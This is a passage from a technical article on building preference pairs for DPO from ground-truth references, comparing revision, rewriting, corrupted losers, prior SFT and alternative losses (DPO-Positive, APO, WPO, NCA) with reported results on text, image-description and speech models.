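| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Own answer | 24% | −6.9, −4.4 | −2.7, −12.0 |

The first and last rows both use winners from GPT-4 Turbo, but DPO on the revised winners scored 5 to 7 points higher than DPO on the unrevised ones. SFT on the unrevised winners improved the model slightly, so the harm in the last row came from contrasting them with the losers. This harm was hard to see in the training curves, because the probabilities of winners and losers moved in much the same way in both cases.

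Revision made winners from outside the model usable, but with DPO, the revised pairs worked no better overall than pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a judge. They did better overall only with APO-zero, whose best checkpoint gained 7.65 points, and even then the judged pairs did better on AlpacaEval. The revisions were also less minimal than their name suggests, since they shared only slightly more tokens with the losers than two independent samples shared with each other.

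CLAIR doesn't use ground truth, but a reference can guide the editor. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models that describe images. They gave GPT-4V the image, the model's description and a reference description, and asked it to correct the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible. The reference supplies the facts, while most of the wording remains the model's.

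This approach requires a call to a capable editor for every pair, and patterns in its edits can become a new cue for telling the winner from the loser. Very light edits are also a problem, because the gradients of two nearly identical outputs mostly cancel. The equivalent in speech would be to resynthesise only the mispronounced words, which requires a model that can edit part of an utterance without leaving an audible join.

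### Letting the model rewrite the ground truth

A model can also write the winner itself, with the reference in its prompt. Suppose its usual answer gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened. Given a reference with the correct year, 1869, it can write its usual kind of paragraph with the right date. The developer then removes the reference from the prompt and pairs this paragraph with an answer the model wrote without the reference. Both answers are in the model's style, so style reveals less about which one is the winner, and the model should assign the winner a higher probability than it would assign the reference.

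An answer the model writes after seeing the reference needs to be checked for correctness, because the model may misread the reference, and for copying. One way to detect copying is to compute the answer's log-probability under the original prompt, without the reference. If it is as low per token as the reference's, the model has probably copied. Phrases such as "according to the answer provided" also need to be removed, or they will identify every winner.

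The closest measured case is the two-stage speech training that Vu and colleagues call Bridge. In the first stage, each winner started with the first 60% of a recording's tokens for CosyVoice, or the first 40% for GPT-SoVITS, and the model generated the rest. The second stage used whole recordings.

Bridge did not improve GPT-SoVITS's word error rate on either test set, but it did better than ordinary DPO. On the first set, the rate stayed at 9.50% with Bridge and nearly doubled with ordinary DPO. On the second, it rose from 4.27% to 4.87% with Bridge and to 5.25% with ordinary DPO.

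The first stage may be more useful than the second. With winners from Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice's error rate was roughly 3.2% after the first stage, about as low as after ordinary DPO with the same source, but rose to 4.27% after the second. Stopping after the first stage would be worth testing with real recordings too.

### Damaging the ground truth to make the loser

A developer can keep the ground truth as the winner and insert an error into a copy of it to make the loser. For the caption "A man in a red coat is holding an umbrella", the loser might replace "umbrella" with "guitar". Voice, style and length stay the same, so the error is almost the only difference. This method needs no scorer, and a program or a language model can make the changes with little effort.

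When false details are added to a reference description of an image, they may be errors the model has never made. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to POVID and HALVA, which both build losing responses this way. On AMBER, a test of image description, 34.7% of the responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B contained a hallucination. POVID lowered the rate to 34.3% with 17,000 examples, and HALVA lowered it to 32.2% with 21,500. RLAIF-V, which pairs the model's own samples, lowered it to 16.2% with 16,000. These results fit the objection, though the methods also differ in other ways.

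A plausible improvement is to choose the error using the model's own probabilities. In the loser, the developer can replace "umbrella" with the wrong object to which the model gives the highest probability at that point. This would target mistakes the model is likely to make, though it is an inference from the objection and not a tested method.

Likelihood displacement typically occurs when losers are this close to their winners. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, gives this as a reason for choosing DPO-Positive, a loss described below, over plain DPO. The model may also learn to avoid traces of the editing instead of the error itself. For example, if a developer splices a wrong word into a recording, the model may learn to avoid the splice instead of the wrong word.

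### Fine-tuning on the ground truth first

The weight DPO gives a pair can fall almost to zero while the winner is still too improbable for the model ever to generate it. A winner with almost no probability under the reference model can in principle be learned, because a language model gives no output a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty for producing it is finite. Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that the penalty is infinite and such a winner can never be learned. The practical obstacle, as in the "Canberra" example, is that the loss can reach the same margin by lowering the loser's probability instead of raising the winner's.

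On-policy alignment (OPA) addresses this by running SFT on the references and the corrected descriptions before DPO. Unlike DPO, SFT doesn't weight its updates less as the margin grows, so it keeps raising the winners' probability. The fine-tuned model then becomes the reference model for DPO, so every margin starts again at zero, but the winners are already fairly probable.

The table shows the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination. The figures in brackets are the share of objects in the image that the responses mentioned.

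| | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% (51.6%) | 31.8% (51.9%) |
| SFT only | 23.2% (52.8%) | 21.4% (54.1%) |
| DPO only | 22.6% (48.0%) | 27.5% (50.4%) |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% (47.9%) | 12.8% (48.3%) |

The two stages together did much better than either alone. On the smaller model, SFT shifted the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.276 nats per token, and DPO then shifted them by only another 0.025. DPO still halved the hallucinations, but it also made the descriptions more cautious, and they left out some of what was in the picture.

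Several details limit what this result shows about ground truth. The 4,800 "ground-truth" descriptions were the preferred responses from an existing preference dataset. The DPO stage also used the minimally corrected descriptions as winners, compared intact images with partly masked ones, and had an extra term to keep the winners' probability high. Without that term, the share of the 7B model's descriptions that repeated endlessly rose from 0.6% to 6.7%.

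Prior SFT also doesn't remove the source cue. The speech models in Tian et al. and Li et al. had both been through SFT, yet they still did better with their own ranked samples. If the losers come from the checkpoint before SFT, SFT may even widen the difference in style. It seems safer to draw new losers after SFT and repeat the source-classifier test on them.

### Adding a likelihood term

Among the changes to the loss, the simplest adds SFT on the winner. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

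$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $m$ is the implicit margin, $|y_w|$ is the winner's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. They trained Llama 2 70B on school mathematics, drawing 30 solutions per problem and pairing right ones with wrong ones. The human-written solution joined the right ones, so that even a problem the model never solved had a winner.

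With $\alpha = 1$, one round raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8% and made the winners less probable. Running SFT on the winners first didn't help plain DPO, which then scored 60.3%. Three more rounds with the added term raised accuracy to 81.6%.

The new term keeps part of the signal alive after the pair's weight collapses. In the gradient, the winner's log-probability now has the coefficient

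$$\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}$$

For a 200-token winner with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and the likelihood part stays at 0.005. Once the margin passes about 3, the likelihood part is larger. From then on, the model mostly imitates the winner and learns little more from the comparison.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, analyse a version of the loss that doesn't divide by length. In this version, the likelihood part is 1 from the start, 20 times the DPO part, so training resembles SFT throughout. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over a small dataset, this loss drove the winners' probability towards 100% and took the model far from its reference. The same value of $\alpha$ can therefore have quite different effects in different codebases.

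A likelihood term can keep the winner probable, but it doesn't remove a cue that reveals the source. It raises the probability of everything in the winner, including the hiss on a recording or the layout of a written answer. Most of Pang and colleagues' winners were probably the model's own solutions, so any such cue was weak. Li and colleagues' experiment used ground-truth winners, and adding an SFT term prevented most of the damage but not all.

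DPO-Positive takes a more selective approach, with a penalty that applies only when the winner falls below its probability under the reference model. Writing $r_w$ for the winner's implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda\,\max(0,\,-r_w)\big)$$

Suppose the winner's reward is −0.3 and the loser's is −0.9. Under DPO, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. With $\lambda = 5$, DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 1.5, so the number inside the brackets drops to −0.9 and the loss rises to 1.24. The push to make the winner more probable becomes about 12 times as strong. Once the winner is back to its probability under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO again, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. DPO-Positive therefore suits pairs that are too similar better than pairs that are too easy.

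Cho and colleagues compared these losses in single runs, using IFEval to test instruction following and GSM8K to test maths. Bounded DPO, their own method, replaces the loser's probability in the loss with the average of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the loser's probability can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from raising the winner's probability.

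| Loss | IFEval, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The differences are much smaller than in Pang and colleagues' experiment, and the likelihood term slightly lowered the GSM8K score. The benefit of keeping the winner's likelihood from falling evidently depends on how far it would otherwise have fallen.

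DPO-Positive is often abbreviated to DPOP, but Sun (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different loss in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*. Sun's loss penalises the reference model's most likely answer whenever the trained model still assigns the loser a higher probability than the winner. With a ground-truth winner and a self-generated loser, the loser may stay more probable for the entire run, so the penalty would never switch off.

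### Anchoring each probability

DPO's loss depends only on the margin. Anchored preference optimisation (APO), which D’Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced alongside CLAIR, also specifies which way each probability should move. Its two versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of winner and loser. APO-zero makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable. APO-down lowers both, the loser more than the winner, and is meant for winners that are worse than what the model already writes.

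APO-zero also gives each output a separate weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is 0.25 at the start and shrinks as that output's own reward moves away from zero. Suppose training has pushed the loser's reward to −5 and left the winner's at 0. In DPO the margin is 5, so the weight on both outputs falls to 1.3% of its starting value. In APO-zero the loser's weight is almost gone but the winner's stays at 0.25, so the model can still learn from the winner even when the loser is easy to suppress.

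However, the source cue remains, and if it raises the winner's own reward to 5, that weight disappears too. In the CLAIR experiment, APO-zero did badly with GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers as winners but gave the best results with the revised ones.

### Reweighting pairs by their probability

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) keeps the DPO loss but reduces the influence of pairs that the model would be unlikely to generate. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, imagine drawing two outputs from the current model and keeping them only if that pair is in the dataset. A pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities, so they multiply its loss by a length-adjusted version of that product:

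$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma(m), \qquad w(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)$$

Training treats the two weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by shrinking them. In the default version, they also adjust each token's probability for how confident the model is at that point.

At the log-probabilities in Yan and colleagues' mathematics data, a dataset solution paired with one of the model's own samples would have a weight of about 0.17 before the confidence adjustment, compared with 0.49 for two of its samples. WPO so favours pairs whose ground truth resembles the model's own writing, which should weaken the source cue. It can't restore a weight that has fallen close to zero, because it only multiplies that weight by another number.

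Training with WPO instead of DPO on preference data from other models raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. But when Zhou and colleagues tested the two weights separately, the loser's weight gave nearly the full benefit, while the winner's weight usually did worse than plain DPO. A self-generated loser is already close to what the model would produce, so for ground-truth pairs WPO mostly adds the winner's weight, which didn't help when used alone.

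*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also objects that a proper correction would divide the model's probability by the probability under whatever model produced the data. For a human recording, nobody knows the second probability.

### Four losses on the same recordings

Vu and colleagues repeated their CosyVoice run on real recordings, changing only the loss and $\beta$. They tested DPO, WPO, APO-zero and noise contrastive alignment (NCA). Like APO-zero, NCA treats the winner and loser separately, and it has a term that restrains growth in the winner's likelihood. The first three columns show word error rates, and the last shows the change in the recordings' log-probability per token at $\beta = 0.1$.

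| Loss | LibriTTS, β = 0.1 | Second test, β = 0.1 | LibriTTS, β = 0.01 | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87% | 4.27% | 3.87% | |
| DPO | 4.59% | 6.33% | 29.78% | −0.348 |
| WPO | 4.81% | 6.58% | 25.57% | −0.295 |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.70% | 3.77% | +0.083 |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.74% | 3.67% | +0.033 |

Treating the winner and loser separately turned a harmful run into a mildly useful one and made it far less sensitive to $\beta$. WPO was no better than DPO at the higher $\beta$, as the experiment with separate weights would suggest.

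The gains were small, though, and didn't fully carry over to GPT-SoVITS. For that model, APO-zero raised the error rate on LibriTTS from 9.50% to 11.78% and lowered it on the second test from 4.27% to 3.83%. The LibriTTS error rate rose even though the recordings became more probable. A better source of winners helped more than a better loss alone. With Qwen3-TTS utterances as winners, APO-zero lowered CosyVoice's error rates to 3.32% and 2.65%.

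### Choosing by situation

Teams with **a reliable scorer** can rank the model's own samples and use the ground truth to help score them. None of Xiao and colleagues' 84 training runs on ranked samples left the model below its SFT starting point, whereas training on ground-truth winners sometimes has. The loser should be a poor but ordinary sample. If the scorer is a judge model, its instructions can rule out some irrelevant cues in advance. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses judge prompts that forbid penalising differences in reasoning length. On prompts where every sample fails, the ground truth can serve as the winner, preferably in only a small share of the pairs.

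If only references are available, the first step is to check whether they can be used to score the model's answers, for example by comparing final answers or transcripts. If they can't, the references can be used to correct the model's answers, or the model can rewrite the references, with APO-zero as the training method in either case. Damaged copies of the references are a fallback that takes less work when the model's typical errors are known. Where rewriting is impossible, as it often is in speech, the evidence favours APO-zero or NCA over DPO. The run should then be short, and the result should be compared with the starting model. Further SFT on the same references is a necessary baseline, since it may do just as well.

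If a model is far below the references, SFT should come first, because ranking can't select good outputs that the model never produces. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, whose samples were weak, learned slightly more from other models' outputs than from its own, while the stronger Llama 3 8B learned more from its own. Both did best with a mixture of their own samples and GPT-4 Turbo's answers, scored together. Once SFT has made good outputs reasonably common, the pairs should be built from new samples. If SFT stalls early, corrected versions of the model's own answers are an easier target than the original references.

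Once a model's answers are about as good as the references, a developer can no longer assume that the ground truth wins. If the references would score 8 out of 10 and the model's usual answers 9, making the references more probable could lower the model's quality. A blind comparison of a hundred references with the model's answers will show whether the model has caught up. If it has, ranked samples are the natural source of pairs. For existing pairs whose winners are weaker than the model's answers, APO-down is the better choice. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' dataset where about 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct, APO-down changed the average score by +0.6 and +3.5 points on the two versions of the test, while APO-zero changed it by −2.0 and +1.3. A developer who still wants to include the references can have people label each comparison individually, and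 if the references lose about half the time, an answer's source will no longer predict its label.
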